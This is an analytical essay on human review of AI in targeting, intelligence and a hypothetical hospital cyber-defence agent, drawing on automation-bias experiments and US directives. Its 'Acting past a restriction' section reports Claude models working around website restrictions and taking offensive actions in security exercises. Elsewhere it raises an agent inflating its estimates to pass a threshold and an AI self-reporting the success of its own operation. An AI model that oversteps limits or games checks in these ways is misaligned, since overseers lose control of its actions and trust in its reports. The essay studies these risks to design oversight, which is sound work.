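Reports disagree about what was to blame for the school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that people were at fault. O'Connor refers to media reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings, but gives no details of how AI contributed. Officials who have committed the military to AI may prefer to blame the people involved, who may themselves prefer to blame the software.

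AI could also have contributed without making a mistake. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If one record in 200 were dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five such records. A slower campaign using the same records would have the same proportion of errors, but people would have more time to find them, and the first mistake could alert them to the rest. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school ignores how such systems can amplify existing failures.

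Lawfare also blames how the Pentagon selects targets, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. That is plausible, because the Belgrade bombing involved much the same failures without modern AI. But AI may still have made a difference in Minab. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs, which should show when the target entered the system, whether the age warning appeared on the screen, and who approved the strike after seeing it.

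Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions are a common cause of civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies existing military tasks. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. That may be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir. The Decoder mentions one such feature, which would automatically compare military data with public services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to examine. It would be most useful where the public map had newer information than the military's database.

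### From assessing events to shaping them

Officers using F3EAD act on what they have found and then assess the results. In their essay on "Emergent Intelligence", Grunspan and colleagues propose extending this approach from raids to influencing the behaviour of foreign adversaries. Teams of people and AI would design "subtle interventions", keep measuring the effects and adjust their tactics. The essay takes its model of decentralised decision-making from McChrystal. It appeared in Studies in Intelligence, the CIA's journal, but gives the writers' own views, not CIA policy.

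In the first of their three phases, which is fairly conventional, AI takes over repetitive work and officers verify what it produces. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator that combines data from many sources and can "synthesize new data to fill gaps". In the third, people and AI plan influence operations together.

Filling gaps with synthetic data is riskier than the essay suggests. Such data can help test software or explore a scenario, but it is not evidence of what happened. If the hospital agent replaced a missing log-in record with a likely one, a later step could easily treat the agent's guess as an observation. Every synthetic record would need a permanent label, and the software would have to keep such records out of any assessment that could justify an act.

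The broader objection is that analysts who are trying to change an outcome may stop describing it honestly. In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) argues that the proposal blurs the line between analysis and advocacy, and cites ICD 203's requirement that analysis stay independent of political consideration. Russo does not object to AI that improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions.

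The CIA has long both written assessments and run covert operations, so an essay about shaping events is not in itself a departure for the agency. ICD 203 governs the agency's analysis, not everything it does. Grunspan and colleagues also want people to provide oversight and make the final decisions. Kendall might have welcomed the essay's attention to what the United States can influence.

But Russo's objection is persuasive when the same team runs an operation and reports on how well it is going. In 1961 the CIA officers who planned the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba also judged its prospects, and largely kept the agency's analysts out. Cuban forces defeated the invaders within three days. Wishful thinking is even easier in influence operations, because an adversary who changes course might have done so anyway. If an AI system designs the operation, selects the signs of success and then reports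 that it has found them, nobody outside the team has judged whether it worked. The teams in the essay could avoid this by having separate analysts, with their own access to the evidence, assess the results.

### Acting past a restriction

An AI agent can act on a judgment without anyone having planned an operation. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

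A restriction on a website might mean that the owner does not want automated visitors, or that a page is faulty. A person unsure which would often stop and ask. An AI agent that carries on has in effect assumed that the owner does not object. Its final answer may not mention that assumption, so someone who reviews only the answer could approve work that depended on ignoring a refusal.

Designers also cannot assume that an agent will hold back once it recognises the danger. Anthropic discusses separate incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. It also describes an experiment in which researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody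 has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Even so, the experiment suggests that improving an agent's assessment will not always change what it does.

The hospital centre can test for the same problem by changing the facts in an old case and recording both the agent's estimate and its next request. If the estimated chance of an intruder falls from 70 per cent to 5 but the agent still asks to lock the account, the estimate is not controlling the act. Ordinary software could then enforce the threshold by refusing any lock request with an estimate below 10 per cent. That would help only if the estimates were sound, and the centre would have to watch for the agent raising its estimates to get requests through.

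### What the request leaves out

The officer in the Belgrade case roughly estimated where the arms agency was, but the coordinates looked as exact as any others on the target list. Coordinates have no place for "probably" or "judging by the house numbers". Neither does an agent's request to disconnect a hospital, which consists of the name of a tool and a few settings. Unless the designers add a place for caveats, the request will look the same whether the agent is nearly certain or guessing.

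The age of the evidence is lost just as easily. A record of a building or a gang's internet address becomes less reliable over time. Suppose gangs give up a tenth of their addresses each day. A report that was certainly right when it came out has a 73 per cent chance of still being right after three days (0.9³) and only a 23 per cent chance after a fortnight (0.9¹⁴). An agent that stores the label "gang address" without a date will treat a three-day-old report and a fortnight-old one alike. The relevant date is when somebody last checked the fact, which may be much earlier than the date on the latest document that repeats it.

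The centre's software could therefore reject any request to disconnect a network unless the request includes a probability, the main reason for doubt and the date each essential fact was last checked. Old evidence should block the request automatically, because after Minab it would be unwise to rely on a warning that a busy person can dismiss with a click. An officer could override the block by writing down why the old evidence is still good enough.

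A hand-off between people can also bring in someone who did not help build the case and has not spent hours looking at it in one way. The observers in Kabul, by contrast, had watched the same car for most of a day. The officer who raised doubts before the Belgrade bombing had a fresh view and relevant knowledge, but no power to stop the strike. A single run of an AI agent includes no such person, and starting a second run from the first one's summary would pass on the same mistaken label.

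The hospital's night manager may be the best fresh judge for the hospital centre, because the manager can find out where the pharmacist is and knows which wards would lose their records. The centre should ask them an open question, such as "Where is this pharmacist tonight?", before mentioning ransomware. It should also agree in advance whether the manager can veto a disconnection and what happens if nobody answers the phone.

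## What human reviewers catch and miss

A veto helps only if the night manager or the duty officer can tell when to use it. People who check a machine's advice make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

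Human reviewers can accept a system's wrong output or reject a correct one, and both errors can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen. The software had misidentified their aircraft, and the crews' normal practice favoured the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

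Reviewers who can recognise a mistake also need information, time and authority to stop it. Colin Powell's staff lacked information about Curveball, and the officer who doubted the Belgrade target lacked authority. Suppose the duty officer would recognise 80 per cent of the agent's mistakes, given the right evidence and enough time. If that evidence is on the screen in half of these cases, the officer has time to read it in 70 per cent of those, and 60 per cent of the resulting objections succeed, the officer will stop about 17 per cent of the mistakes (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6).

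Most experiments measure something close to the 80 per cent, because they show people the evidence and let them make the final decision. Their results may therefore overstate how well real review works, although a real officer can call someone for help.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

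People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. That may be right, but these figures count all changed answers, including sensible changes from wrong to right.

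In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 18.2 per cent for the others.

They suggest that the cadets' training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right. The others got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their first guess. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

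Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, is probably misleading. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis counted 516, so it must include many where the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to reject. For a similar reason, the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer.

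Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The other group responded almost the same way in both cases. The hospital centre could therefore show its officers how often the agent has been right in similar cases, provided it also trains them to use the figure.

### Professionals at their own work

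Little of the evidence comes from intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found few tests with human analysts. It still recommends that AI help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification. This division of work is reasonable, but it depends on how well analysts can check AI output, which researchers in the field have barely measured.

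Doctors have taken part in many more experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
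|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of a real system in which pathologists did much better. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 observations the pathologists did harm by adopting its error. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but equivalent to one in ten of the AI's mistakes. Anyone judging a reviewer needs the second figure, because a reviewer who approves everything will look excellent by the first if the machine is seldom wrong.

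Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who received only error-free recommendations with doctors who received some erroneous ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second scored 14 percentage points lower, even though the doctors were free to ignore the model.

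AI-Rx attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The gap may come partly from missing out on good advice and partly from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that helps to separate the two. Participants were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice, so the wrong advice did mislead them.

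Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

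### Explanations, training and judging first

Giving reviewers explanations has had disappointing results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, or how often they followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Explanations may even do harm, because confident and well-structured AI text mimics human reasoning, as *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) points out.

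*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. The duty officer can check a link to the threat report, with its date highlighted, in a few seconds. A page on how ransomware gangs usually behave can be accurate but give the officer nothing to check.

The evidence favours subject knowledge over general AI training. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners did, while the AI-trained physicians still did worse when given flawed advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more radiology training strongly protected doctors against automation bias, but it tested only 20 residents.

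*Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Deciding first does not remove the problem, since some participants in the aircraft experiments did so and still changed right answers to wrong ones. Like a second model, the duty officer would also need the original records, not just the entries the agent kept.

Another option is for the AI to withhold answers when it is unsure. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, which are real cases that people miss. If the hospital agent reports "cannot judge", the officer should not assume that the log-in is probably innocent.

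### A scorecard for AI systems

Some officials have tried to help users by holding AI to analysts' standards. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes MAST, a scorecard that turns ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards into questions about an AI system. An evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 3. A tool that summarises reports would score well on separating information from judgment if it linked each summary to the original reports and documented its assumptions. It would score badly on considering alternatives if it offered only one summary of sparse or confusing material. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they show how to fill in the scorecard but not whether it prevents mistakes.

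Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built two tools, each in a full version designed to score well on MAST and a bare version designed to score badly. For example, the full version of the face-matching tool showed how certain the AI was, and the bare version showed only "same" or "different". In the first experiment, 146 airport security officers compared 80 pairs of photographs. In the second, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security searched documents for a terrorist plot in a fictional city and wrote a report.

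| Average result | Full version | Bare version |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 |
| Officers' time per pair | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Officers' accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Analysts' trust rating | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Analysts' report score | 2.82 | 3.33 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The officers trusted the full version more and spent longer on it, but were not clearly more accurate. The analysts' reports were, if anything, slightly worse with the full version, though a test with 23 people could detect only a large difference.

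The face-matching algorithm was the same in both versions, so the extra features raised trust in a tool that had not become more reliable. The added trust would be an improvement if the officers had trusted the tool too little before, but Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether trust matched reliability.

Their figures also suggest that the officers added little to the algorithm. Alone, it was right on about 60 per cent of the 40 difficult pairs and more than 95 per cent of the 40 easy ones, or about 78 per cent overall. The officers, who could overrule its advice, scored 75 to 77 per cent. They all judged each pair before seeing the algorithm's answer, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that this improved accuracy. Both versions of the experiment included this step, so the results don't show how much it helped.

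MAST is still a reasonable checklist for what a reviewer should be able to see. But a buyer should not treat a high score as evidence that reviewers will catch the system's mistakes.

### Review under pressure

People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have too much to attend to, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates from pathology samples with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. The rate of harmful changes was about 7 per cent with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger under pressure.

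Real reviews may be much more hurried than those in experiments. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. An unnamed intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, just to make sure the person was a man. Sources also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

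Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that reviews lasted only seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They say this in a footnote and give no figures for review times, so the dispute over the 20 seconds remains unresolved.

What the reviewer checked may matter more than how long the review took. Confirming that a target is a man would exclude women the system had marked by mistake, but not men it had marked by mistake, however long the officer took. And if commanders had accepted an error rate of one in ten, a reviewer who let such errors through would have been following policy.

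AI can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps in which 20 people using Maven, the targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Each of those 20 people has far more decisions to check.

*Judgment Under tempo*, a 2026 essay by Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital systems reward quick, readable work, which makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This can happen without anyone intending it. The effect on judgment may be gradual, and it rarely causes an immediate error. The essay doesn't test its argument experimentally, but the concern is plausible. If a centre counts how many alerts each officer closes, careful officers will look slow. Edmondson wants analysts to choose their approach openly. A duty officer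 could do so by recording whether they opened the evidence or only read the agent's summary.

### More safety or more blame

One reading of this evidence is that human review often gives an organisation someone to blame without making anyone safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. If the duty officer clicks "approve" on 200 requests a night and one of them harms a patient, an inquiry will find the officer's name on that approval. The medical trials support this reading, since AI alone often did at least as well as doctors using it. The Patriot accidents also support it, since the crews followed their organisation's established practice.

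The other reading is that review fails when it is badly designed, and better design can fix it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Among experts doing realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an important exception, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are; organisations can change the last two.

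The first reading relies too much on average accuracy. Suppose the hospital agent proposes 100 disconnections, of which 10 are wrong, and the night manager blocks 6 of the wrong ones and 12 of the right ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90 to 84 per cent. But if a wrong disconnection does 190 units of harm and blocking a needed one does 10, as in the earlier example, total harm also falls, from 1,900 units to 880. If blocking a needed disconnection let an attacker do 1,900 units of harm, the same manager would do far more harm than good.

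The second reading is better supported when the reviewer knows the subject and can check a specific fact for themselves, and much less so when they have only the machine's account to read. The experiments here asked people to judge a picture, a diagnosis or a set of documents, so neither reading has been properly tested on agents that act.

Better agents will also make review harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the officer catches 60 per cent of them, 40 remain. If a better agent makes only 10 mistakes and the officer, who now expects none, catches 20 per cent, 8 remain. The hospital is much safer, but the officer now prevents 2 mistakes instead of 60.

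The centre can measure this by slipping test cases into the officer's normal work, some with a planted mistake and some with a correct but surprising recommendation. It should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, or an officer could pass the tests by refusing everything unusual. The tests should come at busy times, including early on Sunday mornings, and any objection should go to whoever could overrule it in a real case. Software must stop an approved test request from reaching the hospital's network.

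## Where to place human review

Planted test cases can show the hospital centre how well its officers review. The centre still has to decide what they should review, because one duty officer can't follow an agent through every log-in in the country. People could make every assessment themselves, approve only the acts that might do serious harm, or set limits in advance and watch the agent, ready to stop it. Each arrangement has good arguments for it, and each lets through a different kind of mistake.

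### Judging, approving or supervising

The case for having people make every assessment is that an action can be no sounder than the judgment behind it. An analyst who has worked through the evidence can defend the conclusion, notice when new facts undermine it and answer for it afterwards. An opinion piece on tradecraft in The Cipher Brief leans toward this view. It proposes using AI to test competing hypotheses on a scale that once took too much work. It also proposes extending the sourcing rules to the data a model receives, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model, so that people stay accountable for the result.

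This arrangement misses mistakes in the work it leaves to machines. According to the same piece, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took in 70,000 data points a second in 2023, or about six billion a day. Analysts can see only a tiny part of that, so software has to choose which part. At the hospital centre, even a careful analyst might never see the help-desk note if the software didn't select it.

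Requiring human approval for consequential acts places review at the point where harm can occur. An agent may make thousands of judgments for each act that could hurt someone, so an officer who reviews only those acts can spend longer on each request. American forces already have a check of this kind. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets.

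But approval can't catch an attack that the agent missed, because the agent requests approval only when it proposes to act. Approval also fails when the approver relies on the same false record as everyone else, as in Belgrade.

When a system must act within seconds, having a person supervise it rather than approve each action may be the only workable choice. A ship attacked by a volley of missiles, for example, may have to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People can still set the limits beforehand, and one person can supervise far more actions than they could approve individually.

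Supervisors miss mistakes that look like normal operation and mistakes that cause damage before anyone understands them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving people's decisions. If the agent can disconnect a hospital in two seconds and the officer needs two minutes to understand why, the officer can only decide whether to reconnect it.

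Whether a person must approve a system's actions or only supervise them is often a matter of policy more than engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts a person "in" the loop. The hospital centre can likewise choose between approval and supervision for each of its agent's tools.

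### Six places to put a person

An agent's run has more possible review points than those debates suggest, and a reviewer needs different things at each:

| Review point | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer may do | What the reviewer cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and permissions | The task, the tools and the worst that each tool could do | Narrow the task or remove a tool | How the agent will handle a case nobody imagined |
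| Source selection | The searches, the sources and a sample of discarded entries | Order a new search or exclude a source | Facts missing from every record the agent can search |
| Assessment | The judgment, its probability, its assumptions and the original records | Change the estimate or send it back | Acts the agent has already taken while collecting |
| Hand-off | The exact act, the age of the evidence and who would suffer from a mistake | Refuse, delay or choose a smaller act | Attacks that the agent never flagged |
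| Execution | What the system is doing, beside what someone approved | Stop it or reverse it | A mistaken act that is going exactly to plan |
| Later scoring | The outcome and the full log, including unreviewed cases | Change the thresholds or permissions | Often, what would have happened without the act |

Reviewing the question and permissions takes little time, because one decision covers every later run. If the agent has no tool for wiping a computer's disk, no officer has to catch a mistaken request to wipe one. Most testing of source selection needs to happen beforehand, on old cases.

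An approval at the hand-off should cover one act and expire quickly. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. A similar problem could arise at the hospital if the officer approves a disconnection at 2:45, the attempt fails, and the agent tries again at 3:20, after the pharmacist has rung from an airport. The software should treat the second attempt as a new request.

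During execution, the officer needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the model. A typed order to stop is just more input text, which the model may not follow. Ordinary software can cut off the agent's access to its tools regardless of what the model writes next.

### What 100,000 log-ins would take

Suppose the country's hospitals record 100,000 log-in sessions in a day, and intruders are behind 100 of them. The agent flags 95 per cent of the intruders and, by mistake, 2 per cent of everyone else:

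| Sessions | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Innocent users | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or 4.5 per cent. The agent distinguishes the two groups quite well, but there are 999 legitimate sessions for each intruder, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

At ten minutes a flag, reviewing them all takes about 349 hours, or 44 eight-hour shifts for every day of log-ins. At 20 seconds a flag, roughly the time one Israeli officer reported spending on each target, it takes about 12 hours. Two people could do that, but they would barely have time to open the threat report for each flag. An officer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 95.5 per cent of the time but would let all 95 intruders through.

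A flag alone doesn't justify locking an account, because a flagged session has only a 4.5 per cent chance of being an intrusion, below the 10 per cent threshold for a lock. The centre needs more evidence, and the account holders are best placed to supply it. Software could ring each of them on a number already on file and ask whether they had just signed in. Suppose, as before, that users would deny it in 95 per cent of intrusions and 2 per cent of innocent log-ins. About 90 intrusions and 40 innocent log-ins would then produce a denial. Officers could review these 130 cases, 69 per cent of them real intrusions, in about 22 hours.

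The calls would also clear about five real intruders, besides the five the agent never flagged. Some people would not answer, and others would press "yes" without listening. Still, asking 2,093 people one question each about themselves is a far better use of human judgment than having one tired officer guess about all of them.

Random checks are a poor way to find the five intruders the agent missed. If staff read 1,000 of the 97,907 unflagged sessions, they have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. The centre would do better to wait for hospitals to report attacks, trace each attack back to the first log-in and ask why the agent did not flag it.

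Staffing sets a hard limit on human review. Keeping one duty officer at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for sick leave and holidays. According to a Pentagon statement cited by Fudan University, the department's AI platform had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents within five months of its launch. Most of them probably do harmless office work, but no employer could assign a reviewer to each.

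### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the agent's mistakes and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same mistake only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share the same blind spot, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20 per cent still get through. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16 × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent of the mistakes get through, three times what the centre would expect if it had simply multiplied.

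The centre can use its planted cases to estimate how often both officers miss the same mistake. If each officer misses 20 out of 100 planted mistakes and they both miss the same 12, the pair misses three times the 4 that would be expected if their errors were independent.

A second reviewer also blocks more of the agent's sound requests. If either reviewer can refuse a request, and each independently refuses 10 per cent of sound ones by mistake, together they will refuse about 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). During a fast attack, those refusals could do more harm than the mistakes the two reviewers prevent.

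So a second reviewer makes sense mainly where a wrong act would do more harm than a wrong refusal, and where the reviewers can draw on different evidence. The duty officer can examine the log-in records while the hospital's night manager finds out where the pharmacist is. Two duty officers reading the same summary would be much closer to the 20 per cent case.

### Sorting the acts

Holding an act for approval stops some mistakes but delays every sound request as well. Let *q* be the share of requests that are wrong and *d* the share of those that the reviewer stops. Let *H* be the lasting harm from a wrong act, and *D* the average harm that delays and mistaken refusals cause for each sound request. Holding the act is worthwhile when

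*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

Reversibility lowers *H*, because someone can undo the act before it does much damage. Urgency raises *D*. With invented figures, the comparison for each request looks like this:

| Act | *q* | *d* | *H* | *D* | Harm that holding prevents | Harm that holding causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one account | 30% | 60% | 10 | 15 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Disconnect a hospital, attack expected within hours | 10% | 60% | 190 | 5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
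| Disconnect a hospital, attack under way | 10% | 60% | 190 | 100 | 11.4 | 90 |

On these figures, the agent should lock accounts at once but wait for approval before disconnecting a hospital, unless an attack is already under way. This exception is the most uncomfortable case because it lets a machine do something very harmful by itself. People therefore have to decide in advance by writing a narrow condition that ordinary software can check, such as files being scrambled on at least three of the hospital's machines. A gang could easily stage three suspicious log-ins, but it could hardly meet this condition without mounting a real attack.

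The resulting scheme gives each act its own rule:

| Act | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Urgency | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read permitted records | Usually nothing to undo | Low | Varies | The agent acts, and staff check a sample |
| Lock one account | Yes, within minutes | Low | High | The agent acts above the threshold, and an officer reviews it within 15 minutes |
| Disconnect a hospital before an attack | The connection, but not the harm to patients | High | Moderate | The duty officer and the night manager must both approve |
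| Disconnect a hospital during an attack | The connection, but not the harm to patients | High | Extreme | The agent acts only if the preset condition holds, and an officer reviews it at once |
| Wipe a hospital's computers | No | High | Low | The agent has no tool for this |

Many small actions can have the effect of a large one. Locking 60 accounts at one hospital could leave its night shift without patient records almost as surely as disconnecting the network. The software should therefore count locks and, after perhaps five at the same hospital in an hour, hold any more for the officer to review.

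The centre also needs a default for when no reviewer is free. Requests tend to arrive together because a gang may attack many hospitals at once. If 12 requests arrive together and each takes ten minutes, a lone officer will finish the last one two hours later. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its intended time, area and other limits to end it or ask the operator before continuing. Stopping is often the safe choice for a weapon, but if the hospital centre does nothing, an attack might succeed. Its default should therefore be the strongest action that is easy to reverse. The agent could lock the suspicious accounts and keep ringing the night manager, but it should never treat the lack of an answer as approval.

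Random audits cover the acts that nobody reviewed. Suppose staff pick 300 account locks at random and find none that broke the centre's rules. They can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all locks did, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean cases less than about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample has to be random, because staff who choose the odd-looking cases will miss mistakes that look ordinary. Disconnections are too rare for sampling, so staff should examine every one.

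The parts of this scheme have quite different support:

| Part of the scheme | Basis |
|---|---|
| Give reviewers a specific fact they can check | Experiments, though few on intelligence work |
| Have reviewers judge before they see the agent's answer | Experiments, which show a partial benefit |
| Use random audits | Well-established statistics |
| Add a second reviewer with different evidence | Arithmetic, but the centre must measure the correlation |
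| Hold harmful acts that nobody can fully undo | Arithmetic on invented figures, and analogy with military strikes |
| Set conditions in advance for extreme urgency | Analogy with missile defence |
| Fall back on a reversible act | Analogy with weapons rules, adapted to the hospital |
| Limit the number of small acts | Reasoning alone |

The rules about acts matter most here but have the weakest support. People in the experiments mostly judged pictures, diagnoses or documents, and the military cases are failures that investigators picked out afterwards. A centre that adopts the scheme should treat the scheme's time limits and thresholds as first guesses and change them as its own records build up.

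### What American rules now require

ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, would cover the hospital agent if an intelligence agency ran it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover the agent even if the Pentagon ran it. Directive 3000.09 is still useful for comparison because it deals directly with machines that act.

| Question | ICD 505 | Directive 3000.09 |
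|---|---|---|
| Who approves the system? | Each agency, for each kind of use | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding, for most autonomous weapons |
| Must a person approve each act? | It names no such step | Only for semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets |
| Can people intervene? | Staff must be able to challenge, reject or replace findings | Operators need clear ways to activate and deactivate functions |
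| What if the system reaches its limits? | It sets no default | The weapon must stop or ask the operator |
| What records must exist? | Regular audits, and data traceability as far as practicable | Technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit |
| Who can waive the main safeguards? | The agency itself, which normally reports the waiver within three days | The deputy secretary of defense, in cases of urgent military need |

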